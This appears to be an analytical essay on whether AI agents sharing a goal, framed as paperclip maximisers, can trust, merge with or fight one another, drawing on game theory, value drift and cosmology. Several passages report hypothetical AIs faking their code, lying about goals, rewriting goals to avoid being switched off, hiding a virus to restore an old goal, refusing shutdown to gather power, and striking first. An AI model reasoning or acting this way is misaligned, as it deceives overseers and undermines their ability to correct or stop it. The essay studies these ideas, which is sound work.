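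Later work narrowed the gap between agents' scores with their own copies and with strangers in another way. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with separately trained partners. The simplest version of off-belief learning, which uses no conventions, scored 20.52 and 20.41. That is about 3 points higher with strangers but about 3.5 points lower with copies, so other-play is the better choice for a machine likely to meet only copies of itself.

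Language models seem to have less trouble with unfamiliar partners than earlier agents did, though they play worse. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between, whereas a mixed team of earlier agents would have scored much lower than either agent's own team. Both models are from 2025, and the evidence is preliminary. Perhaps they avoid private codes because they learned about such games from human writing rather than by practising alone.

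### When each knows something the other doesn't

A shared code book doesn't help if the agents can't send messages or if sending them uses too many resources. Suppose one of two furnaces is lit each day, with equal chances, and A can see which one but B can't. They make 10 million clips if both go to the lit furnace and none otherwise. Without a message B has to guess, so they average 5 million. A one-word message would be worth sending as long as sending it reduced output by less than 5 million clips.

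Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner built their theory of teams around calculations of this sort. Each member has a rule that turns what it knows into a decision, and the problem is to find the best set of rules for the team. A set of rules can still fall short of the best when each member's rule is the best reply to the others', as the thin wire shows. Radner found conditions that rule this out. The most important is that the team's payoff is a smooth, single-peaked (more exactly, concave) function of the decisions.

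The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published an example in 1968 that looks almost as well behaved but is much harder. In paperclip terms, a wagon of steel stands at a random point $x_0$ on a straight track, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 metres. A knows exactly where it is and can push it to a new point $x_1$. B then has to place a crane at some point $\hat{x}$, as close to the wagon as possible, but its reading of the wagon's position has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Both want to minimise the average of

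$$0.04\,(x_1-x_0)^2 + (x_1-\hat{x})^2$$

If B could see what A sees, A would leave the wagon alone, B would put the crane right above it, and the cost would be zero. With the blurred reading, if each machine's action has to be a fixed multiple of what it observes, the lowest possible cost is 0.96. If A instead pushes the wagon to the nearer of two marks, at +5 and −5 metres, B can almost always tell which mark it is at, and the cost drops to about 0.40. A has in effect used the wagon to send B a message. Fixed multiples are the best rules in problems like this one for a single controller with a perfect memory, but Witsenhausen showed that they needn't be when two controllers divide the information between them.

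*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) measures how hard it is to plan for agents that share a goal but observe different things. In its model, the world has a finite number of states. At each step, each agent makes its own observation and chooses an action, and the agents receive a single shared reward. The question is whether any pair of policies will earn at least a given total in a given number of steps. With one agent that sees the whole state, a computer can answer this in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With two agents that see different things, the question is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can exist. Under a widely believed assumption, the worst cases take more than exponential time. The problem is this hard even if the two agents' observations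 would together reveal the whole state.

In the proof, the planning problem is a puzzle about tiling an enormous floor, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each agent learns the position of one random square and has to say which tile belongs there. A doesn't know which square B has, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both use the same correct tiling of the whole floor. Finding the best policies is therefore at least as hard as tiling the floor. The NP-complete problem of finding the best joint strategy in simple common-payoff games is just as hard for a single planner, but here the difficulty comes from dividing the information between the agents. If A and B could freely share all their observations, they would face the easier problem of a single agent.

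Exchanging everything usually has drawbacks. An earlier version of the paper, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, mentions two robots pushing a box, which may do better if they don't talk often, because talking takes time away from pushing. The result is also about finding the best plan in the worst case, and A and B may be content with a good one. Many tasks are easier than the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to polynomial time, including some in which each agent's actions don't affect the other's part of the world.

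### The same goal, different expectations

Disagreement about the facts, unlike anything described so far, can give A and B a reason to harm each other. Suppose they have one factory and can run it by method X or method Y. Both expect Y to yield 50 million clips, but A expects 80 million from X and B expects 30 million.

A would give up as much as 30 million clips to get its way, and B would give up 20 million. If A can seize the controls by destroying enough steel for 25 million clips, it attacks, because it expects to end up with 55 million clips instead of 50 million. If B was right about X, they end up with 5 million. A can't settle the dispute by offering B a larger share of the clips either. A selfish B might accept, but this B doesn't care who gets the clips and objects only because it thinks there will be fewer of them.

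Whether the disagreement can last depends on where it came from. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two agents who start with the same probabilities, called priors, and revise them correctly in the light of different evidence. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then those probabilities must be equal. The same is true of expectations like 80 million and 30 million. When A hears B's figure, it learns that B has probably seen something discouraging, so it lowers its own. B raises its figure for the corresponding reason, and if they keep exchanging figures they end up with the same one. Copies of one program are good candidates to reach such agreement, because their priors are part of the program.

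Machines from different makers may have different priors, and then each can know all the other's evidence and still think the other is wrong. This also gives A a reason to lie. When A and B had the same beliefs, B had nothing to gain by exaggerating its skill. But if A is convinced that B will misread the evidence, then by A's estimate it can gain 30 million extra clips by inventing a successful trial of method X. B can foresee this and will distrust even honest reports, so private information hinders cooperation here too, as it did when the selfish agents bargained.

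Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what two parties with different priors should want from a machine that acts for both. In their example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Each gets 20 if the machine always cuts the cake in half, but expects 27 if it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour. A machine that gives fixed weights to their interests can't follow the second policy. The best policies shift weight over time towards the party whose prior better predicted what the machine has seen.

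Alice and Bob each want the cake for themselves, but nothing in the mathematics requires their utilities to differ. If a machine acts for two maximisers of $C$, with starting weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, then after observations $o$ it should choose the action that maximises

$$w_A P_A(o)\,E_A[C \mid o] + w_B P_B(o)\,E_B[C \mid o]$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of those observations under A's prior, given the machine's earlier actions, and $E_A[C \mid o]$ is the number of clips A would now expect from the action. A single agent would reason this way if it started out unsure which of the two priors to trust. With equal weights and no observations, it would expect 55 million clips from X and choose X over Y, although B would expect 20 million fewer clips from X than from Y.

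A trial run may suit both of them better. Suppose it reduces the final total by 1 million clips and will show which of them is right about X, and that each is confident in its own figure. A expects the trial to support X and lead to 79 million clips, while B expects it to rule X out and lead to 49 million. If they tossed a coin to decide who takes control, A would expect 65 million and B 40 million, so both prefer the trial. The danger is greatest when no trial is possible, for example because the method can be used only once.

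Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave two examples in which AIs might refuse to merge into a single successor. In the first, the AIs have different goals, as one wants at least 60 per cent of the universe to be paperclips and the other wants at least 60 per cent to be staples. In the second, they have different beliefs. Two AIs find a safe that opens only with the right combination, and each attempt costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Because their priors differ, each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its guess and expects 2.7 units. A merged AI with the average of their priors would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying one, and keep the money. So the original AIs would refuse to merge.

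Dai's calculations count what each AI gets for itself. The result is quite different if both AIs care about one shared total, where a dollar counts the same whichever AI gets it and the contents count only once. Suppose for simplicity that each AI is certain the other's guess is wrong. The table lists the total A expects, then the total B expects.

| | B keeps its dollar | B tries its guess |
|---|---|---|
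| A keeps its dollar | 4, 4 | 2, 4.7 |
| A tries its guess | 4.7, 2 | 2.7, 2.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same goal. Whatever B does, A expects the total to be 0.7 higher if it tries its own guess, and B expects the same of its own guess. So both try, and each then expects a total of 2.7, although both would have preferred the total of 4 from keeping their dollars. Parfit's argument that a common aim can't be self-defeating in this way doesn't apply, because A and B no longer rank the possible plans in the same order. Dai's merged AI would keep both dollars, so two AIs that cared about the shared total would agree to the merger that the two AIs in his example refused.

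## How could two agents find out that they share a goal, and would it stay shared?

In most of the examples so far, A has known what B wants. If B were a stranger, A would at first have only B's word for it. Suppose B arrives at A's steel pile and says that it too maximises $C$, the total number of paperclips. An agent that wanted the steel for staples would have good reason to say the same. B can offer to show its source code, but it could show A a harmless program that it doesn't actually run. The programs at the wire mill could cooperate after reading each other only because each read the code that the other was really running.

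A pessimist might conclude that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war. As they get better at checking evidence, they also get better at faking it, so A can never trust B and does best to destroy it. Being copies wouldn't help much, because B might only be posing as a copy. An optimist would reply that war wastes steel both agents could have used, and that rational agents would avoid this waste by merging. They would build a single new agent that serves them both and hand everything over to it.

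The pessimist is probably right that B can't prove beyond all doubt what it wants, but A only needs to be confident enough in B's honesty to make trusting it worth the risk.

### How sure does A have to be?

Suppose A can either trust B or attack at once. If A trusts B and B is genuine, they will make 100 million clips between them. If A trusts an impostor, the impostor will take all the steel and there will be no clips. An attack always succeeds but ruins 30 per cent of the steel, so it leads to 70 million clips whatever B wants. If $p$ is the probability that B is genuine, A should trust it when

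$$100p > 70$$

which means $p > 0.7$. In general, if an attack ruins a fraction $d$ of the steel, $p$ has to be above $1-d$. A war that wasted only 5 per cent would be worth starting unless A was more than 95 per cent sure of B.

The threshold is lower if the attack might fail. Suppose A has an even chance of winning. It then expects 35 million clips from attacking an impostor, but still expects 70 million from attacking a genuine B, because B will make the clips if A loses. A should trust B if $100p > 70p + 35(1-p)$, which means $p$ must be above about 54 per cent.

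A can raise $p$ by testing B. Suppose $p$ starts at 50 per cent and A sets a test that a genuine B always passes and an impostor passes one time in ten. If B passes, $p$ rises to 91 per cent. If a cleverer impostor would pass six times in ten, one pass raises $p$ only to 62.5 per cent. A second pass raises it to about 74 per cent, but only if the tests are independent, and a trick that works on one may well work on the other.

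B could also give A some steel. If B really wants paperclips, it loses nothing as long as A does too and makes them at least as well from the same steel. An impostor that wants staples would lose the staples it could have made. B has its own doubts about A, so it would probably send a few tonnes at a time and watch what A did with them. But an impostor could also give generously now if it expected to seize all the steel later.

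Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that a group of AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals their goals and nothing else. They also expect an AI spread over light years to find it hard to hide its goal, because it would have to store its code in many places and coordinate the deception between them. Either idea would help, but the AIs could trust the program's results only as far as they could be sure that each had submitted the code it runs.

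### Fear of the other's fear

B is making the same calculation about A, so A also has to consider whether B might attack out of doubt even if B does share its goal. A householder who meets an armed burglar has a similar problem, because each may shoot in the belief that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether such fears could reinforce each other, and whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

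In Schelling's first models of players who calculate, fear does not build up gradually. One of them, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), gives each player a payoff of 1 for peace, $h$ for a surprise attack on the other, $-h$ for suffering one, and 0 if both attack. Each player also has some probability $P$ of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by accident, and both players know both probabilities. Peace is stable if each $P$ is below $1-h$. With $h$ at 0.7, the limit is 30 per cent, which corresponds to A's 70 per cent threshold because it leaves a 70 per cent chance of no such attack.

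If both players are below the limit, neither has a reason to attack, and each can see that the other has none. If one is even slightly above it, the other will attack in self-defence, and both attack at once. Schelling found a spiral among players who act from nerves, where each becomes more likely to shoot as the other looks more likely to. He asked whether rational players could do the same, since a player who calculates picks the better option and doesn't just become somewhat more inclined to attack. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes another of Schelling's models, in which false alarms produce such a spiral. A false alarm may lead either player to attack by mistake, and each becomes more likely to attack because it knows this about the other.

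Schelling also noticed that a player may benefit from making itself less dangerous. If two business partners who distrust each other keep separate padlocks on their vault and one can't afford his, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, A might pay for B's alarm system so that B doesn't strike first out of fear of a surprise attack.

Fear can also spread among calculating players when they are unsure of each other's preferences. Baliga and Sjöström modelled two countries that each decide whether to buy new weapons, knowing their own cost of arming but not the other's. Suppose these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 9, a country loses 10 if it is unarmed against an armed rival, and being the only one armed is worth 0.1. For nearly all countries, the best outcome is that neither side arms. Only those with costs below 0.1, about one in ninety, would arm whatever the other did.

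The one-in-ninety risk is enough to set off an arms race. It leads countries with costs up to 0.21 to arm too, which raises the risk, so countries with costs up to 0.331 arm as well. After 25 steps of this reasoning, every country arms. Baliga and Sjöström proved that the same happens however small the advantage of being the only one armed, as long as the costs are suitably spread out. The reasoning stops early if few enough countries have low costs, and it never starts if everyone knows one side's preferences and that side is peaceful.

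Talk can help, even though nothing forces the countries to tell the truth. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, countries with moderately low costs of arming make a hawkish statement and all the others make a dovish one. If both statements are hawkish, neither country arms, because each has shown that it is not among the most aggressive. If only one is hawkish, both countries arm. If both are dovish, the countries usually don't arm, although the most aggressive ones make the dovish statement and then arm anyway. The moderately tough countries gain by admitting that they are tough because they care most about matching what the other side does. If the most aggressive countries are very rare, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

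### Would a genuine sharer simply yield?

For Schelling's players, and Baliga and Sjöström's, being attacked unprepared is terrible whoever the attacker is. For a maximiser of $C$, how bad it is depends on the attacker. If a genuine B destroys A, B will carry on making paperclips. The table gives the total number of clips in millions, assuming as before that a surprise attack succeeds and ruins 30 per cent of the steel. A doesn't yet know which column applies.

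| | B is an impostor | B is genuine and trusts A | B is genuine and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusts B | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| A attacks | 70 | 70 | 40 or 70 |

The last figure depends on how much more damage two attacks do than one. If two attacks ruin twice as much steel as one, the total is 40 million clips. Attacking a genuine B then means 30 million fewer clips whether or not B attacks, so A can ignore B's fears and the threshold stays at 70 per cent.

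If a double attack does no more damage than a single one, the figure is 70 million and fear matters again. Suppose each machine is genuine and thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to be genuine. If A expects a genuine B to attack, A can expect 63 million clips from trusting B and 70 million from attacking, so A attacks. B reasons the same way, so they fight even though each is nearly sure that they share a goal. But A would trust B if it thought there was more than a 26 per cent chance that a genuine B would trust it, so fear leads to a fight only if the machines are very pessimistic about each other.

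A could avoid the damage by surrendering as soon as B attacks. This saves the full 100 million clips if B is genuine and can use all the steel, but surrendering to an impostor loses everything. If A has an even chance of winning when it resists, the calculation is the same as for an attack that might fail, so A should surrender only if it is more than 54 per cent sure that B is genuine.

However, the attack itself is evidence that B does not share A's goal. Suppose A was 90 per cent confident that B did, and that impostors always attack. If genuine sharers attack one time in ten, A's confidence falls to 47 per cent, and it should fight back. If they attack one time in five, the attack is weaker evidence, so A's confidence falls only to 64 per cent, and it should surrender.

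If B could rely on a genuine A to surrender, B would get 100 million clips by attacking a genuine A and 70 million by attacking an impostor, so it would do at least as well by attacking as by trusting, whatever A was. A habit of yielding would therefore encourage agents that really share a goal to attack one another, perhaps harmlessly, to find out who yields. It would also help impostors, who could take a paperclip maximiser's steel by claiming to share its goal and attacking it.

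### Merging

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested a way for agents to cooperate without continuing to trust each other. He compared two AIs to two companies. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep managers and staff working in the company's interest. Two AIs could avoid that problem too by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transferring all their knowledge and property to it. Dai thought that checking the new AI's goal while building it would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

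For two genuine maximisers of $C$, the weights don't matter, since

$$wC + (1-w)C = C$$

for any weight $w$. An impostor that wants staples is in an awkward position. If it keeps up the pretence, it has to help build an AI that will make no staples. It would do better to admit what it wants and bargain for some weight on staples. So merging gives it a reason to be honest about its goal, which an ordinary promise of cooperation does not.

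B could still agree to the merger and hold something back. The two AIs might build the successor where both can watch and hand over their property bit by bit, so that neither is ever very vulnerable. But A can't monitor property it doesn't know about. If B has a secret store of drones, it can wait for A to dissolve itself into the new AI and then attack. So A has to verify what B owns, even though it no longer has to verify B's goal.

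Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one in this way. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might instead all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to check that each has done so. He noted that this could stop when only two groups were left, because there would be nobody outside both groups to check.

A more basic objection is that an AI may have no utility function that anyone can copy out and average. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which consist of a vast number of numerical weights adjusted in training. Any goals such a system has may be spread through those weights and mixed up with everything else it has learned. One reply is that the AIs would only need to find the part of each network that does the valuing, without writing it out as a formula. If some AIs have no such separate part, those that do may be able to merge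 and outcompete them. That is a guess about future AIs, and it doesn't show how two networks without such a part could merge today.

Exact copies can merge more easily. If A and B have the same weights and the same agent-neutral goal, they can give all the steel to one of them and switch the other off. Neither has to understand the goal for this to work.

### Changing a goal to win trust

An agent normally has a strong reason to keep its goal. A paperclip maximiser would judge a switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips it would lead to, and keeping its current goal would nearly always lead to more. Miller and colleagues describe an exception. The AI may get more paperclips by changing its goal if the change makes others treat it better. This only works if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its goal.

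In their story, a paperclip AI about as clever as a human realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. Later it gives a third each to paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check its goal. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

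The AI worries that its former self may have cheated. A paperclip maximiser would rather pretend to change its goal than really change it, and its second choice would be to change but hide a virus that later restores the old goal. The AI therefore spends a lot of computing power searching itself for such a virus. Anyone else who relied on the new goal would have the same worry.

Two agents that share a goal can lose it by agreeing to change their goals in bargains with outsiders. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by both adopting a goal that values the two products equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 40 million of each product, and submission would mean 100 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. If each product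 has a weight of one half, war is worth 40 million and submission 50 million, so they submit. After agreeing to both changes, the former paperclip maximiser wants as few paperclips as possible.

It could have prevented this if, when it first changed its goal, it had added a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standards of the original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it, since the original goal would still partly guide its behaviour, and in general an agent has less to offer by changing its goal the more firmly it protects the old one.

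Miller and colleagues see this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They argue that a more intelligent AI will better understand which changes to its goal would win over others, so its goal will come to depend on its intelligence. They accept that the thesis holds for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around, because it doesn't need to win anyone over. Where many equally advanced AIs compete and a slight disadvantage is fatal, they expect nearly all of them to end up with almost the same goal, one that helps them survive. If that goal were each AI's own survival, the AIs would still come into conflict.

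### Would a paperclip maximiser dare to build a stronger one?

Even without outsiders, A has to trust the machines it builds. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) argued that this need for trust could stop a paperclip AI from taking over the world. He set his argument in a "jungle economy", where a stronger agent can take whatever it likes from a weaker one without losing anything itself. A paperclip AI starts without that strength and has to acquire it.

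Gans assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with more specific goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. A paperclip AI that switched on such a specialist would face the same problem that humans face with AI. The specialist would have different goals, want more resources than its maker could spare, and be strong enough to take them. It would use everything to gain more power, leaving its maker with no paperclips. The paperclip AI would therefore leave the specialist switched off. It would still build research AIs, since these have no power to take anything, and it would trade for steel.

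Gans argued that even if the paperclip AI programmed the specialist to gather resources and hand them over, the specialist could never be quite sure it had done enough. It would keep collecting power and refuse to switch itself off as long as it saw some chance that it might need more power.

The AI could instead give the job to a copy of itself. By Gans's definition, a control problem exists only if maker and machine have different interests. If A maximises $C$, a faithful copy has the same interests as A. A wouldn't need the copy to give the steel back, because the copy would turn it into paperclips itself. Gans conceded that his result fails if an AI can improve itself and still keep its original goal, and he left open whether one can.

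His argument is stronger when applied to an AI that wants only its own paperclips. That AI has a strong reason not to switch on a more powerful copy of itself, because the copy would be a rival. So an agent-neutral goal, which makes two maximisers safe for each other, may also remove an obstacle to their becoming powerful enough to endanger everyone else.

### How fast would the goal drift?

All of this depends on the copy having the same goal as the original. An exact copy is easy to make, but it is no cleverer than the original. An improved copy has different code, and A may find it hard to check that the changes haven't altered the goal. Value drift is unintended change in an agent's goal as it learns, is modified or is copied.

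Suppose each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the goal, and that a changed goal never changes back. After 10,000 copyings in a row, the chance that a line of descent has changed at some point is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1 per cent. If an unchanged A meets a machine from a different line after that many copyings, it can be 99 per cent confident that they still share a goal. Its confidence falls to the 70 per cent threshold for a first strike only after about 357,000 copyings.

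A machine's chance of having a changed goal depends on how many copyings separate it from the original, not on how many machines there are. If every machine makes two copies of itself and then shuts down, and the copies do the same, 20 rounds produce about a million machines. Each is 20 copyings away from the original, and only about 20 of the million will have a changed goal. A could reduce the number of copyings by making every new machine from a stored master copy. It could also compare each copy with the original and scrap those that differ. That catches copying errors, but not changes caused by learning or by improvements with unforeseen effects.

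The 1 per cent figure also assumes that machines with changed goals multiply no faster than the rest. Suppose instead that each change shifts a machine's goal slightly from making paperclips towards making more machines, so that the changed machines grow in number 0.1 per cent faster in each round of copying. After 10,000 rounds, about 96 per cent of the machines will have a changed goal, so a low error rate should not reassure A much if the errors make machines multiply faster.

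In *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player runs a paperclip-making AI that eventually sends self-copying probes into space. Some of the probes undergo value drift and become drifters, which attack the loyal probes. The player has limited points for designing probes, so points spent on combat can't go towards speed or copying. Real drift might be milder than in the game, and a probe that had merely come to prefer red paperclips to blue ones might still be willing to make a deal.

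## How does the size of the reachable universe change the answer?

Probes that leave home in opposite directions may end up so far apart that nothing one does can ever affect the other. Two maximisers in that position can't fight, trade or test each other's honesty, whatever their goals are. The distance required depends on the speed of light and the expansion of space.

### How far could a paperclip maximiser get?

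Gravity holds our galaxy together with its near neighbours, but the space between such groups of galaxies is expanding. In the standard model of cosmology, constant dark energy drives the expansion, and distances between groups will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light sent today will never reach some galaxies, however long it travels.

Let $a(t)$ be the factor by which these distances have grown at time $t$, compared with today, $t_0$. When distances are twice as large, a light year of travel covers only half a light year on a map drawn today. So the farthest galaxy the signal can reach is now at a distance of

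$$r = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, each 12 billion years would add half as much to $r$ as the previous 12 billion, and the total would be about 17.3 billion light years. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, used the measured densities of matter, radiation and dark energy and got 16.5 billion. He estimated that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, roughly 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. About three of them slip out of reach every year. In around 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our own group will be left.

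A ship that kept up a constant fraction of the speed of light could travel that same fraction of the distance light can reach. At 10 per cent of light speed, that means a thousandth of the volume and about 20 million galaxies. But expansion slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes, so the ship would have to keep accelerating to maintain its speed. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assumed that probes get one push at launch and then coast.

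| Launch speed | Farthest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

"Eternity in Six Hours" counts only bright galaxies. Ord's count would put around 10 billion galaxies in the last row. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid, and a swarm of solar collectors could power all the launches with about six hours of sunlight. The paper describes its assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable. If space held ten times as many large dust particles, it would be hard to get beyond our own group of galaxies.

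All these figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) points out that such a limit exists only in an accelerating universe. Ord explained that if dark energy behaved differently enough, a traveller could reach an unlimited number of galaxies, or the expansion could tear everything apart after a finite time.

Since he wrote, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies, has found signs that dark energy is changing. Mike Peña, reporting for the University of California, put the evidence at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other data are included; physicists require 5 to claim a discovery. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted one model of decaying dark energy and found a 93.8 per cent preference for a future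 that may end in collapse. But according to an article in National Geographic, the results reveal essentially nothing about the future even if they hold up. *Probing departures from ΛCDM by late-time datasets* (2025) still found the standard model statistically robust, and gave 2027 as the expected date of DESI's next major results. So 16.5 billion light years is a good estimate if the standard model is right, but may be badly wrong otherwise.

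### Near, far and out of reach

The table shows what can pass between A and B at various distances, and how much of the territory A can reach is also within B's reach. It assumes that both can travel at almost the speed of light. The last column comes from the volume shared by two overlapping spheres.

| Distance between A and B today | What can pass between them | Share of A's reachable region that B can reach |
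|---|---|---|
| Same planet | Anything, almost at once | Almost 100% |
| 50 million light years | Anything, after at least 50 million years | 99.8% |
| 8.2 billion light years | A message and, just barely, a reply | 63% |
| 16.5 billion light years | Just barely a message | 31% |
| 33 billion light years or more | Nothing | 0% |

On one planet, two maximisers of $C$ can pool their steel, while two that each want their own clips have to bargain or fight.

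Now suppose B is in the Virgo cluster, about 50 million light years away. If A asks a question, the answer takes 100 million years to arrive. Two maximisers of $C$ will waste some effort because each acts on outdated information. For example, A may send a probe to a galaxy that B settled 40 million years ago. They can avoid much of this waste with a rule that needs no messages, such as "each galaxy goes to whoever is nearer".

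They also lose little by waiting. Ord calculated that a delay of a million years before setting out would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies. When A had to decide whether a stranger shared its goal, an attack ruined 30 per cent of the steel. Testing the stranger for a million years would lose a far smaller share, unless an impostor could use the time to arm.

Selfish agents would find it harder to cooperate at this distance. They could trade designs by radio, but whoever sends first has to wait 100 million years to find out whether the other will send something in return. Ord thought that neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before expansion cuts them off. Both sides would know roughly when the last reply could arrive. Near the end, neither could trust the prospect of future trade to keep the other honest, and this doubt may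 undermine earlier exchanges too.

Distance also weakens deterrence. If B breaks an agreement, A learns of it 50 million years later, and A's response takes at least another 50 million years to reach B. A fleet travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would arrive only about half a million years after the light from its launch. Ord noted that the warning an expanding civilisation gives falls towards zero as its speed approaches that of light.

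If A and B are between 16.5 and 33 billion light years apart, they can't affect each other's homes, but their probes can meet in between. News of the meeting would never reach either home. Beyond 33 billion light years, even the probes can't meet, so war and ordinary trade are both impossible. If A maximises $C$, it still counts B's clips as a success, though it will never learn how many there are. If A maximises $C_A$, it doesn't value B's clips, but B isn't a rival either.

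The two goals then recommend much the same behaviour, because under either one the best A can do is make as many clips as possible with what it can reach. (An A that wanted only a certain number of clips in the world might stop early if it thought B had made enough.) The goals differ earlier, when A decides whether to send out copies that will never come back. According to Ord, a probe can go at most 8.2 billion light years away and still return, and about 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance. A machine that wants clips in its collection at home can't use anything beyond it. A maximiser of $C$ will send copies to all 20 billion reachable galaxies, even though it will lose touch with most of them, as long as it expects them to keep the goal. An A that doesn't count a copy's clips as its own would gain nothing from those one-way journeys.

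### Sharing the sky or racing for it

Suppose an empty galaxy lies halfway between A and B and contains enough metal for 100 trillion clips. A slow probe uses 5 trillion clips' worth of metal, and a fast one uses 40 trillion. Whoever arrives first gets the galaxy, and if both arrive together, each has an even chance of getting it. The table gives A's expected gain, then B's, each in trillions of its own clips.

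| | B sends a slow probe | B sends a fast probe |
|---|---|---|
| A sends a slow probe | 45, 45 | −5, 60 |
| A sends a fast probe | 60, −5 | 10, 10 |

Both send fast probes and together gain 20 trillion clips. Staying at home wouldn't help, because a fast probe is worth at least 10 trillion whatever the other does. Two maximisers of $C$ would send one slow probe and gain 95 trillion. They don't care whose probe it is, but they need a rule for who sends it.

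Extra speed can waste a great deal of fuel. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion-powered probe that has to stop a 30-gram payload weighs 13.6 tonnes if it arrives at 80 per cent of light speed. At 99 per cent it weighs 1.28 billion tonnes, about 94 million times as much, so they assumed antimatter rockets for the higher speed. An agent with no rivals would go faster only if the additional galaxies were worth the extra fuel, but an agent in a race can end up with nothing if it is slightly slower.

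In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what happens if many colonists race like this for a very long time. In his model, "seeds" land at stars or other sources of material, grow into colonies and send out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed places, which he thought would be especially hard against seeds moving at a good fraction of light speed. Colonies have different values, or can develop them, and are free to act on them. Those that stop to build something lasting fall behind. Eventually the frontier consists only of colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, even if few of the original colonists cared about speed.

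Hanson found that at the very front, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives, on average, to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could trade the surplus for extra speed and pull ahead. So a colony turns nearly everything it can grow in the time available into seeds, and almost all of them perish on the way. Colonists who keep the same values but fall behind try to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because colonists in a hurry ignore any resource that can't support fast growth.

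This would be a disaster for paperclip maximisers, because a colony that stops to make clips loses its place at the front, and machines that make hardly any would come to occupy the frontier. Two maximisers of $C$ could avoid the waste if all their descendants kept the goal, because it wouldn't matter to any of them which one arrived somewhere first. Selection in Hanson's model requires colonists with different values and many generations.

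Armstrong and Sandberg questioned whether there would be many generations. Hanson's colonists make short hops, but a probe that can cross to the next galaxy can reach a distant one by coasting for longer. One star system could launch probes at every reachable galaxy, and each arrival could then launch probes at every star around it. Two steps might be enough, which would leave little room for selection or drift. Sandberg cautioned in *Space races* (2018) that this scheme wasn't designed for maximum speed, and that competition within a civilisation might lead it to expand differently. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier*, also thought the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

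Agents that share a goal can still have a reason to hurry. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that civilisations might rush to occupy the universe even if all of them would be content to leave it empty, because each fears that another will get there first and use the resources against it. A and B would have the same reason to rush if they suspected that a staple maximiser was coming.

### What if there are infinitely many paperclips already?

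The universe almost certainly continues beyond anything A can reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* describes limits on what one observer can see or affect, which aren't edges of space. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites an estimate, with 99 per cent confidence, that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, and mentions no known upper limit. Nautilus' *Could the universe be finite* calls an infinite universe a reasonable default because nobody has found evidence that space has an edge or closes on itself.

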